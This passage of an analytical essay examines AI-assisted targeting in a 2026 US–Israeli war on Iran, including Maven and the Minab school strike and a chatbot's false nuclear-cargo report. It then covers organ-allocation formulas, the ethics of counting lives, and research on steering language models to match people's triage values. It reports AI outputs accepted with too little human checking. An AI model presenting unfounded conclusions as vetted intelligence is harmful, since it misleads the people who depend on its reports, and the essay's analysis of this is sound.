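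The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

### The school in Minab

One of the buildings hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles struck it and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts range from 156 to at least 168. In September 2026 the United States had still not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026), although unnamed officials had confirmed American involvement to reporters.

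Several news organisations give similar accounts of the original mistake. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The school had since gained its own walls, entrances and playground, all visible from above. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's software was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late.

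Maven's part in the strike is less certain. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials thought the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. By October, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review had told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had trusted such recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

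The two accounts are compatible. People kept a wrong record, software recommended a strike based on it, and other people approved the strike. But the claim that Maven recommended the school comes from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether planners would have chosen the site from the old list without the recommendation. It is also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence, or how long the last reviewer looked at the file. Nothing in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* or the other accounts suggests that software ordered the attack by itself.

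According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike began in March and had been nearly complete for months, but senior officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command had since added new public data to help it locate civilians and had made dozens of adjustments to Maven. AI now checks additional data on what a building is used for, according to 72news.ru's summary, *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*. Keating adds that Palantir's upgrades make Maven recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

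The new data are probably more useful than the second review. If Maven had checked the old record on Minab again, the record would still have listed a military base. A separate source could have contradicted it, and Albergotti mentions that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. Some defence officials still privately think that a similar strike is likely, perhaps because a public listing can reveal a mistake only if it includes the building.

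### How long could anyone look?

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. The sum is correct, but it assumes that a single officer considers every target in turn, without a break, on the day of the attack. More generally,

time per target = (number of reviewers × hours each works) / (number of targets × reviewers per target).

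The table uses hypothetical staff numbers and assumes that reviewers spend all their working time on review. Its last column uses Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day, although no air force struck that many in a day.

| Staffing | Time per target, 1,000 targets | Time per target, 5,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| One officer for 24 hours | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 reviewers for 12 hours, one per target | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
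| 20 reviewers for 12 hours, two per target | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers for 12 hours on each of two days, one per target | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last row is the most relevant to Minab because, according to Albergotti, people usually review fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The 86-second figure is therefore probably too low for the whole process, though it may be about right for a commander who personally approves every target. All these figures would be lower if reviewers also had to consider targets they went on to reject.

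Suppose a proper check, with new satellite images and a search for civilian use, takes two hours. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 2,000 hours, or about 84 people working 12 hours a day for two days. That is a lot of specialists, but not an impossible number for a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. If software raises the number of targets to 5,000 without speeding up the checks, the force would need about 420 reviewers.

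The reviewers would also find their work discouraging. If one target in 100 is wrong and a 14-minute check catches 80 per cent of errors, a reviewer spends about 30 hours checking for each error caught, and may well start clicking "accept" without checking. Across 1,000 targets, though, the checks would prevent eight of the ten wrong strikes.

Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at new information. The New York Times reported that the images of Minab were seven years old, so two minutes with a current image might have been more useful than half an hour with the old ones.

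### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

During the same war, an AI mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. It rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to CNN. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a detailed retelling, in which events went roughly like this:

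1. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo list, together with public information and classified intercepts.
2. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into an intelligence report and sent it out.
4. Officers accepted the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and military aircraft took off.
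5. Officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

The third step caused much of the problem. The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Officers cannot check the raw intercepts behind every report, so they rely partly on its format. A standard format normally means that a trained analyst has read the sources, weighed them and written a conclusion, but AI can produce the same format without anyone having done that work.

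If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, officers would probably have asked what it was based on. The standard format hid the answer's origin, so they had less reason to ask. Similarly, a nurse who would doubt a chatbot's guess about a patient's blood would have little reason to doubt the same guess on a printed laboratory form. Labelling each statement as coming from an intercept, a public record or a chatbot's inference would have alerted officers and added very little reading time.

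Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to question or explain where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

People were in the loop throughout, including the analyst, the officers who planned the boarding and the officials who stopped it. Most of them could have done their own jobs perfectly and still missed the mistake, because a careful check of the boarding plan would not have shown that its premise was false. The public accounts do not explain why somebody looked again. CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used or, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, what the ship was carrying.

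### Was the speed worth the risk?

The main military argument for these systems is that an opponent will not wait. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The argument is strongest in defence. A crew with a minute before a missile arrives cannot hold a two-hour review. An attacker trying to hit a moving launcher has little more time.

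The case for checking targets quickly is much weaker for a building. The United States chose when to start the war, and a fixed site in Minab would have been in the same place a week later. Surprise may be a good reason to strike 1,000 targets at once, since it gives an enemy no time to move people and equipment. Staff could still check fixed targets for months before such an attack and spend the last two days looking for changes.

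Supporters also argue that software would make fewer mistakes than tired people with too much to read. The Vincennes crew might have held fire if a screen had displayed "climbing". At Minab, people had overlooked changes in satellite images that software might have flagged, and Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same error. The argument is plausible, and the Air Force's planning experiments give it some support. But nobody has published the error rate of Maven's recommendations in Iran, or of staff working without it, so it is unknown whether Maven reduced errors overall.

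Even a lower error rate could mean more deaths. If software halves the share of wrong targets from 2 to 1 per cent but lets a force strike 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, the number of wrong strikes rises from 20 to 50. The software would be better only if the extra strikes achieved enough to justify the extra mistakes, or shortened the war.

So far there is little sign of that in Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Maven may have produced the targets its users asked for, but a longer list of targets does not show whether destroying them will end a war.

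On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The events in Minab and the near-boarding support this concern, since people approved both operations. A source familiar with military policy also told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

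The War on the Rocks article also argues that existing reviews cannot keep up, but it proposes redesigning them with more AI. A second system could challenge each recommendation, looking for legal problems, risks to civilians or political damage, and give the commander the best case against the strike. This resembles the checker in the Nairobi clinics. It could work well if the second system had different data, but not if both systems used the same outdated database.

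Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result after a strike. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would reduce the speed that the systems were bought to provide, but an audit need not. Without an audit, the staff who approve targets will not know how many earlier targets were wrong.

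## Can a trade-off between lives be written as a rule?

An audit can establish whether a building was a school, but not how many civilian deaths a military gain would justify. Hospitals face a similar question whenever several patients need the same organ. Transplant services in the United States and Britain use formulas to decide who receives it, and these formulas show which trade-offs their designers accepted.

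### The American lung score

Since March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, has ranked patients for each donated lung by a score out of 100, called the Composite Allocation Score. When a donor becomes available, a computer scores every suitable patient, and the one with the highest score gets the first offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the score's original weights and a revised set, which took effect in May 2026.

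| What earns points | Maximum at first | Maximum since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant, up to five years | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| A blood type that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| A height that few donors match | 5 | 4.72 |
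| Having donated an organ in the past | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

A guide from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, explains how patients earn these points. For adults, the formula for urgency is

urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24,

where d is the number of days the patient would probably live during the next year without a transplant. Someone with 30 days gets 17.9 points. Losing those 30 days would add 5.7 points, while a drop from 330 days to 300 adds only 0.4. Points for survival after the transplant rise in a straight line, by about 4.7 for each expected year.

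*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains the difference. A patient who can wait only four days loses a quarter of her remaining chance of an offer with each day, whereas a patient who can wait 100 days loses 1 per cent. The shape of the curve is therefore a moral judgement, as the weights are.

### Who chose the weights

OPTN's lung committee began by asking analysts to work out, for the first time, the weights implied by the old system. That system sorted patients into 36 groups, starting with those within 250 nautical miles of the donor. A patient 251 miles away could rank below a much healthier one 249 miles away. For lungs from adult donors, the analysts found that distance had accounted for about 81 per cent of the weight and medical priority for 10 per cent.

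The committee then invited patients, families and professionals to compare the criteria in pairs, using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Only 196 people took part, and they were volunteers rather than a representative sample. Most thought urgency and survival after a transplant mattered equally and should each make up about a quarter of the score. They also favoured a weight of about 12 per cent for past organ donors. The committee gave past donors 5 per cent, partly because they very rarely need a lung and a higher weight would have taken points from other criteria.

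Simulations estimated how many deaths different weights would lead to. The old system produced 435 deaths on the waiting list. With 10 per cent of the weight on distance, the new system produced 260 if urgency and later survival counted equally, and 231 if urgency counted twice as much. The committee chose equal weights because they gave the most predicted survivors overall when deaths in the two years after a transplant were included. Adding up deaths this way is also a moral choice, because it treats a death on the waiting list as no worse than one two years after surgery.

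In early results reported by RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before 2017. Some of that improvement may have come from better medical care over the same years.

### Five more points for distance

In October 2025, HRSA reported that lungs had increasingly gone to patients out of turn since the new score began. At the time, the lung committee was working to improve access for patients with blood type O, who can normally accept lungs only from type O donors (OPTN, 2025). OPTN's board told the committee to simplify the logistics first.

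On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 per cent, which cut every other weight by about an eighteenth. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), the committee had unanimously expressed "discomfort" with any change, because out-of-turn transplants had already fallen almost to their earlier level. Asked what the board should do if it insisted on acting, nine committee members supported 15 per cent and three abstained. New modelling linked weights above 15 per cent to more deaths on the waiting list.

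The 2021 simulations give a rough idea of the trade-off. Moving from 10 to 15 per cent raised waiting-list deaths from 260 to 269 and shortened the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles. The simulations used a different distance formula, so the nine extra deaths are not a forecast for 2026.

The board had a serious argument, because a ranking protects nobody if hospitals ignore it. But the committee could reply that closer scrutiny was already solving the problem. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, says the committee unanimously "opposed" the change, which is stronger wording than in the minutes. In public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two transplant doctors from Florida warned that older patients with scarred lungs may need organs from further away. The change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent.

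### Why British livers went to older patients

Britain has offered many donated livers through a national formula since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, had 781 people on its liver list in March 2025. The charity British Liver Trust describes three goals that it considered. Need puts the sickest patient first, utility puts first whoever would live longest after the transplant, and benefit puts first whoever would gain the most extra life. The service chose benefit, and calculates it roughly like this:

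Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in those years without it.

Researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplementing their records with synthetic data. Older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease but very different median scores.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
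|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Expected days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The formula counts at most five years (1,826 days) of survival, so younger and older patients both come close to the maximum after a transplant. A 30-year-old who might live for decades with a new liver gets almost no more credit for it than a 65-year-old who might live for ten years. The remaining difference is how long patients would survive without a transplant. Older patients would probably die sooner, so their calculated gain is larger.

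The five-year limit was set when the service lacked longer-term data. The American lung score has the same limit, but there it is doctors of older patients who complain. One likely reason is that survival after a lung transplant is much shorter, so five years is long enough to show differences between patients. The American formula also scores urgency separately instead of subtracting it from later survival.

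The British scheme reduced deaths on the waiting list in the short term. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations acknowledged this but asked the service to consider survival beyond five years and to include quality of life. One patient had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa. The service was reviewing the scheme that year. The liver policy from NHS Blood and Transplant (2025), which took effect that October, lists changes to how many livers a centre may accept and to the rules for splitting a liver, but none to the score.

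### Three patients and one organ

Suppose one organ suits three patients. A would live two years without it and twelve with it, a gain of ten years. B would die within a month without it and live five years with it, a gain of about 4.9 years. C has waited longest, is no sicker than A, and would gain four years. A gets the organ if it goes to whoever would gain the most years, B if it goes to the sickest, and C if it goes to whoever has waited longest.

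A designer might combine benefit and urgency in a weighted sum. Let A score 1.0 for benefit and 0.3 for urgency, and B 0.49 and 1.0. If benefit carries a share w of the weight, A wins when

w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0.3 > w × 0.49 + (1 − w) × 1.0,

which means when w is above about 58 per cent. As with the threshold for the sepsis alarm, better data cannot tell the designer what w should be. The scale matters too. If the designer decides that two years is no emergency at all and gives A zero for urgency, the threshold rises to about 66 per cent.

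C cannot rank first at any value of w, because A does at least as well on both measures and the formula leaves out waiting time. A queue is easy to understand and in principle gives everyone a turn, but only patients who survive the wait reach the front. Until 2005, the United States allocated donor lungs mainly by waiting time. The British scheme uses waiting time only for patients with certain less common liver problems.

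Under the British five-year limit, A's gain shrinks to three years, because she would live two of the five anyway, while B's is still 4.9. B now ranks above A on benefit as well as urgency, and gets the organ whatever the weights. The organ therefore goes to the patient who gains about half as many years, even if the designer wanted to maximise years of life.

### Counting the quality of a year

Length of life is not all that patients care about. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) also takes account of health:

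QALYs gained = extra years of life × quality of those years, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health).

A treatment that improves health without extending life also produces quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses them to judge which treatments the health service should pay for, not to rank patients on a list.

Suppose two patients would each gain ten years from an organ, and one will go on using a wheelchair, a condition that survey respondents rate at 0.7. She would gain seven QALYs and the other patient ten, so the other patient gets the organ. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in 1987 because her disability is one misfortune and being denied treatment because of it is a second. The ratings are also questionable, because they often come from members of the public imagining a disability, and people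 who live with one tend to rate their lives higher.

Peter Singer and colleagues replied in 1995 that people who did not know whether they would be disabled would choose the system that produced the most healthy life overall. That argument is reasonable for a choice made in advance, but it is less reassuring to someone who already uses a wheelchair and would be choosing to rank herself last.

Another reply is to count every added year equally, as an alternative measure from the American Institute for Clinical and Economic Review does. But then ten bedridden years count for as much as ten active ones, even if a better drug would have kept the patient active. It seems fairer to count the improvements a treatment brings and ignore disabilities it leaves unchanged. The recovery of the liver patient on the sofa would then count, and so would the wheelchair user's added years, with no deduction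 for the disability.

### Scoring patients for ventilators

In spring 2020, American hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. Douglas White and Bernard Lo proposed a widely copied scheme in which patients with fewer points had priority. The scheme used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. A patient got one point for a SOFA total below 6, two for 6 to 8, three for 9 to 11 and four for 12 or more. A serious long-term illness added two points, and one likely to cause death within a year added four.

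A patient with a SOFA total of 7 and a serious long-term illness therefore had four points and ranked below a patient with a total of 10 and no such illness, who had three. The first patient was more likely to survive the infection, but the scheme gave more weight to how long each would live afterwards.

Disability groups objected that such plans treated some lives as less worth saving. An older Alabama plan even listed severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator. Alabama dropped it in April 2020 after federal civil-rights officials intervened, and Pennsylvania soon removed rules that automatically gave lower priority to people with particular disabilities. Supporters of scoring replied that a doctor may consider a disability when it affects the chance of surviving the illness. This argument justifies points for short-term survival much better than points for long-term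 life expectancy.

The racial objection applies to both kinds of points. Long-term illnesses are more common among Black Americans, partly because of poorer living conditions and medical care. SOFA also gives up to four points for a high level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Those four points could raise the SOFA total of somebody with long-standing kidney failure from 5 to 9, and their triage points from one to three, even if they were no sicker from Covid-19. In 2021 Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death relative to white patients'.

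White and Lo responded by proposing to give less weight to long-term prognosis and extra priority to patients from deprived areas. Some critics wanted to drop scoring. A lottery would treat the groups equally, but it would give ventilators to more people who would die even with one, some of them from the groups it was meant to protect.

### Should the numbers count?

These disputes stem from a disagreement about whether anyone may add up benefits to different people. Utilitarians think so, because they count each life equally and so count five lives five times as much as one. They can also argue that anybody who did not know which of six patients she would be should want the rule that saves five rather than one.

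In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek denied that a rescuer must save the larger number of people. He imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He argued that each of the five would lose only his or her own life, and that nobody would suffer a loss five times as large. Tossing a coin leads to three deaths on average, while always saving the five leads to one.

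Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon replied with an argument that does not add up losses. If one person is on each side, a coin toss is fair. But if a second person joins one side, still tossing a coin treats her as if her life made no difference, and she can reasonably complain. Critics such as Michael Otsuka answered that her complaint works only in combination with another person's, so the argument depends on adding after all. Even so, Taurek's view is very hard for a public service to accept, because OPTN would have to be indifferent between rules that produced 435 and 260 deaths in its simulations.

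Adding up benefits without limit leads to strange results too. In 1990, Oregon ranked treatments for its public insurance programme by benefit per dollar. The first draft placed capping teeth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill, because tooth caps were so cheap that their small benefits added up. Oregon withdrew the list. Many philosophers therefore accept adding up similar losses, such as deaths, but don't accept weighing a great many minor benefits against one death.

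A separate idea, which Derek Parfit called the priority view, is that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. On this view, B should get the organ in the three-patient example if each year for B counts more than 2.04 times as much as a year for A. But it is unclear who is worse off. B is closer to death, but if A is 25 and B is 70, A would die having lived far less. The health economist Alan Williams argued on similar grounds that people who have not yet had a "fair innings" should have some priority.

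Lotteries make most sense when patients' claims are nearly equal. The American lung score is calculated to four decimal places, and waiting time breaks exact ties. One extra day of predicted survival after a transplant adds about 0.013 points, which can put one patient ahead of another, although no doctor can predict survival to the day. Drawing lots among patients whose scores are within about a point of each other would better reflect that uncertainty. Lotteries can also be weighted, as they were when hospitals in Pittsburgh allocated scarce Covid-19 drugs.

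### Three ways a rule can fail

Some objections to an allocation rule would disappear if its predictions were correct. American laboratories used to estimate kidney function with a race-adjusted equation that overestimated it in Black patients, so these patients started accruing waiting time later. Correcting this error did not require anyone to reconsider how much waiting should count. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that hospitals corrected the waiting times of 21,119 candidates between January 2023 and June 2025, by a median of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with an initial rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others.

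Better predictions can also change who gets priority. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a proposed heart score whose top-ranked candidates had a 15.7 per cent risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2 per cent under the current system. The new score is better at finding the sickest patients, but that does not show that they should receive transplants first.

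Other objections would remain even if the predictions were perfect, because the rule uses proxies for what matters. It uses five-year survival in place of years of life gained, and straight-line distance in place of the difficulty of delivering a lung. Designers can fix this by measuring something closer to the real goal, if the data exist.

The dispute over the lung score's extra five points is mostly of a third kind. Even with perfect predictions and an exact measure of transport problems, a patient could still refuse to accept more deaths in return for shorter journeys. People have to argue about that, and OPTN helps by publishing its weights. By the summer of 2026, nearly 350 people had objected through the Lung Transplant Foundation's website, and they could name the number they wanted changed. The British charities, by contrast, complain that they cannot tell how much each factor in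 the liver score counts.

A rule can fail in more than one way at once. If Britain extended the liver score's five-year limit to twenty years, the score would measure years of life more accurately, and more livers would go to younger patients. More 65-year-olds would then die waiting, and the service would have to decide how many of those deaths to accept in exchange for the extra years of life.

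## Can an AI system make moral choices as people would?

Few people could say how many deaths a transplant service should accept in exchange for extra years of life, but choosing between two patients is easier. Researchers can collect such choices, work out how much each fact about the patients counted, and use software to predict what the same people would choose in new cases. If the predictions are accurate, the software makes moral choices as those people would, whether or not those choices are good.

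### Learning what people weigh

The usual model assumes that people add up the differences between two patients:

log of the odds of choosing A over B = sum of (weight of each attribute × difference between A and B on it).

Suppose people's choices imply a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent child. If A would gain eight more years than B but has one fewer dependent child, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the model predicts that 57 per cent of people would choose A. If A has two fewer instead, the total is −0.2 and the prediction falls to 45 per cent.

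In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie.

The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to count. Age came up most often, although the instructions had given it as an example, followed by behaviour that affects health and then general health. Another 289 people then made all 28 possible choices between eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers gave each of the eight a score, fitted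 so that

chance of choosing A over B = A's score / (A's score + B's score).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that 81 per cent of people would choose the healthy one. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070, about twice the score of a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

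A score of 0.236 reflects how consistently people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly, so it does not mean that they value the second patient's life a quarter as much as the first's. If everyone thought A very slightly more deserving than B, B's score would be close to zero. Respondents also never judged whether saving two patients of one type is better than saving three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps.

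Although the scores only broke ties, they had a large effect in simulations of five years of matching. The standard algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients of every type. The tie-breaking version matched about the same share overall, but it matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all the difference was among patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. The results barely changed when the researchers used almost equal scores in the same order, so the effect came from the ranking rather than the exact scores.

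Freedman and colleagues present this as a demonstration and do not recommend using their weights. They recruited online workers as participants, and they think a real exchange would have to involve patients, donors and surgeons, and allow for more than two ages.

### Asking the same question again

A single survey can reveal people's moral preferences only if they would give the same answers next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers stay the same by asking them to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people.

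When nearly everyone agreed about a choice, participants picked the same patient about 99 per cent of the time. On three contested choices, they gave their own usual answer only 86 to 88 per cent of the time. One of these choices was between an underweight patient who would gain ten years of life and had an elderly dependant, and an obese patient who would gain twenty years and had no elderly dependant. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

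These percentages understate how often people's answers would differ between two surveys. If someone gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time and her lapses are random, her answers in two surveys will differ about 24 per cent of the time, because either answer could be the lapse.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, and models of different people on about 73 per cent. Some of the disagreement came from the modelling, since models fitted to a perfectly consistent set of rules agreed on only 89 per cent. Even so, people's choices were only a little more similar to their own choices in earlier sessions than to other people's.

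Carelessness is unlikely to explain why people sometimes departed from their usual answers, because they took longer when they did. They wavered most when their own weights gave the two patients similar totals. This is a serious difficulty for the method, because close cases are the most informative about a person's weights and are also the ones a hospital is most likely to want help with.

One response is to average out these inconsistencies. Goldberg's models of clinicians diagnosed patients better than the clinicians did because the models were consistent, but Goldberg could compare the answers with a diagnosis. When someone chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, she may have made a mistake, changed her mind or found the two equally deserving. Using her more frequent answer makes sense if she made a mistake, but not if she changed her mind. If she was indifferent, it turns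 a toss-up into a fixed rule. Doctors or patients might be more consistent than Boerstler and colleagues' participants, who had nothing at stake.

### Steering a language model with instructions

An LLM can work from an ordinary description of the casualties instead of coded facts, and a user can tell it in words which values to follow. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) provides 62 scenarios for testing this in medical triage, the sorting of patients by priority. Each scenario offers several defensible choices, labelled as high or low in one of six attributes.

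| Attribute | Scenarios | What a high setting means |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Save the most people, even by withholding care from those unlikely to benefit |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favour patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries |
| Continuing care | 12 | Stay with the current patient instead of switching to a new one |
| Risk aversion | 8 | Prefer a more certain outcome, even if it is somewhat worse on average |
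| Fairness | 6 | Ignore status, group membership and personal ties |
| Protocol focus | 3 | Follow the rules even when that seems wasteful |

The researchers steer a model by adding a paragraph to its instructions that defines an attribute and describes behaviour that is high or low in it. A user can change the model's priorities by editing this paragraph, without changing the model.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, give an example in which a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him. Without steering, a small model from the French company Mistral chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse. When instructed to give moral desert a high priority, it chose to treat the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

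A model's usual preference can be strong enough to override its instructions. To deal with this, Hu and colleagues ran the model five times with the instructions they wanted and five times with the opposite ones, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose the model chooses option A three times and B twice under "high fairness", and A four times and B once under "low fairness". A's total is −1 and B's is 1, so the system chooses B. Although A won more votes under both instructions, B did better under "high fairness" than under "low fairness".

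With this method, Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, matched the label 83 per cent of the time for high settings and 86 per cent for low ones. Falcon-7B stayed below 50 per cent. In Ravichandran and colleagues' tests of newer models, which used instructions without the voting, the largest model matched the label 74 per cent of the time on average. A model whose choices were unaffected by its instructions would have scored about 50 per cent on that test. Setting such a system to "high utilitarianism" therefore makes utilitarian choices more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The labels are the scenario writers' judgements, so a high score means that the model's choices agree with the writers' understanding of utilitarianism or fairness.

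### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The triage scenarios came out of In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree, so developers have no agreed answers to train software on. Instead, they measure how a particular expert decides and set the software to decide the same way. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (Turek, 2024, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

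The software company Kitware built one of the systems. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an LLM scores each option on the relevant attributes, and a separate statistical step uses the scores to make a recommendation. The system learns an individual's priorities from a few examples. Separating the scores from the recommendation lets a user see whether the software misjudged an option or followed priorities she does not share.

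McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, evaluated systems of this kind using four attributes:

- merit focus, or giving priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, or giving priority to patients with closer ties to one's own unit
- personal safety, or putting one's own safety first during triage
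- search or stay, or looking for more casualties instead of treating those already found

The study recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reports results for 64. Participants first answered questions that measured the four attributes. They then saw decisions by different AI decision-makers, including an unsteered baseline and systems set to match or clash with their own answers, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

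Participants trusted a system slightly more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several, so agreement accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

These results are compatible. One medic might give the matched system 9 out of 10 for trust and the baseline 8, while a more sceptical medic gives them 4 and 3. Both would prefer the matched system, but most of the variation in their ratings comes from how trusting each medic is. A forced choice also leaves out the option of using neither system, so 85 per cent is not the share of decisions that medics would hand over.

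McVay and colleagues also report that the attribute scores predicted how people treated and evacuated casualties in a virtual-reality exercise. This matters because people under pressure may not act as their questionnaire answers suggest. However, their slides don't give effect sizes, and the evaluation was not fully independent, since two of the listed researchers work for Kitware.

The experiment measures people's willingness to delegate to a system whose choices match their own, not whether those choices are right or whether more casualties would survive. A medic who blames patients too readily for their injuries would probably prefer software with the same tendency. Such software also makes a poor second opinion, because it is designed to match her judgment. Two medics at the same aid station could both be satisfied with their software while getting opposite recommendations about the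 same casualties.

The programme's second phase applies the method to cybersecurity. Kitware reports that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60 to 85 per cent. Developers could reach that target by making software more agreeable without improving its decisions.

### A setting for one's own unit

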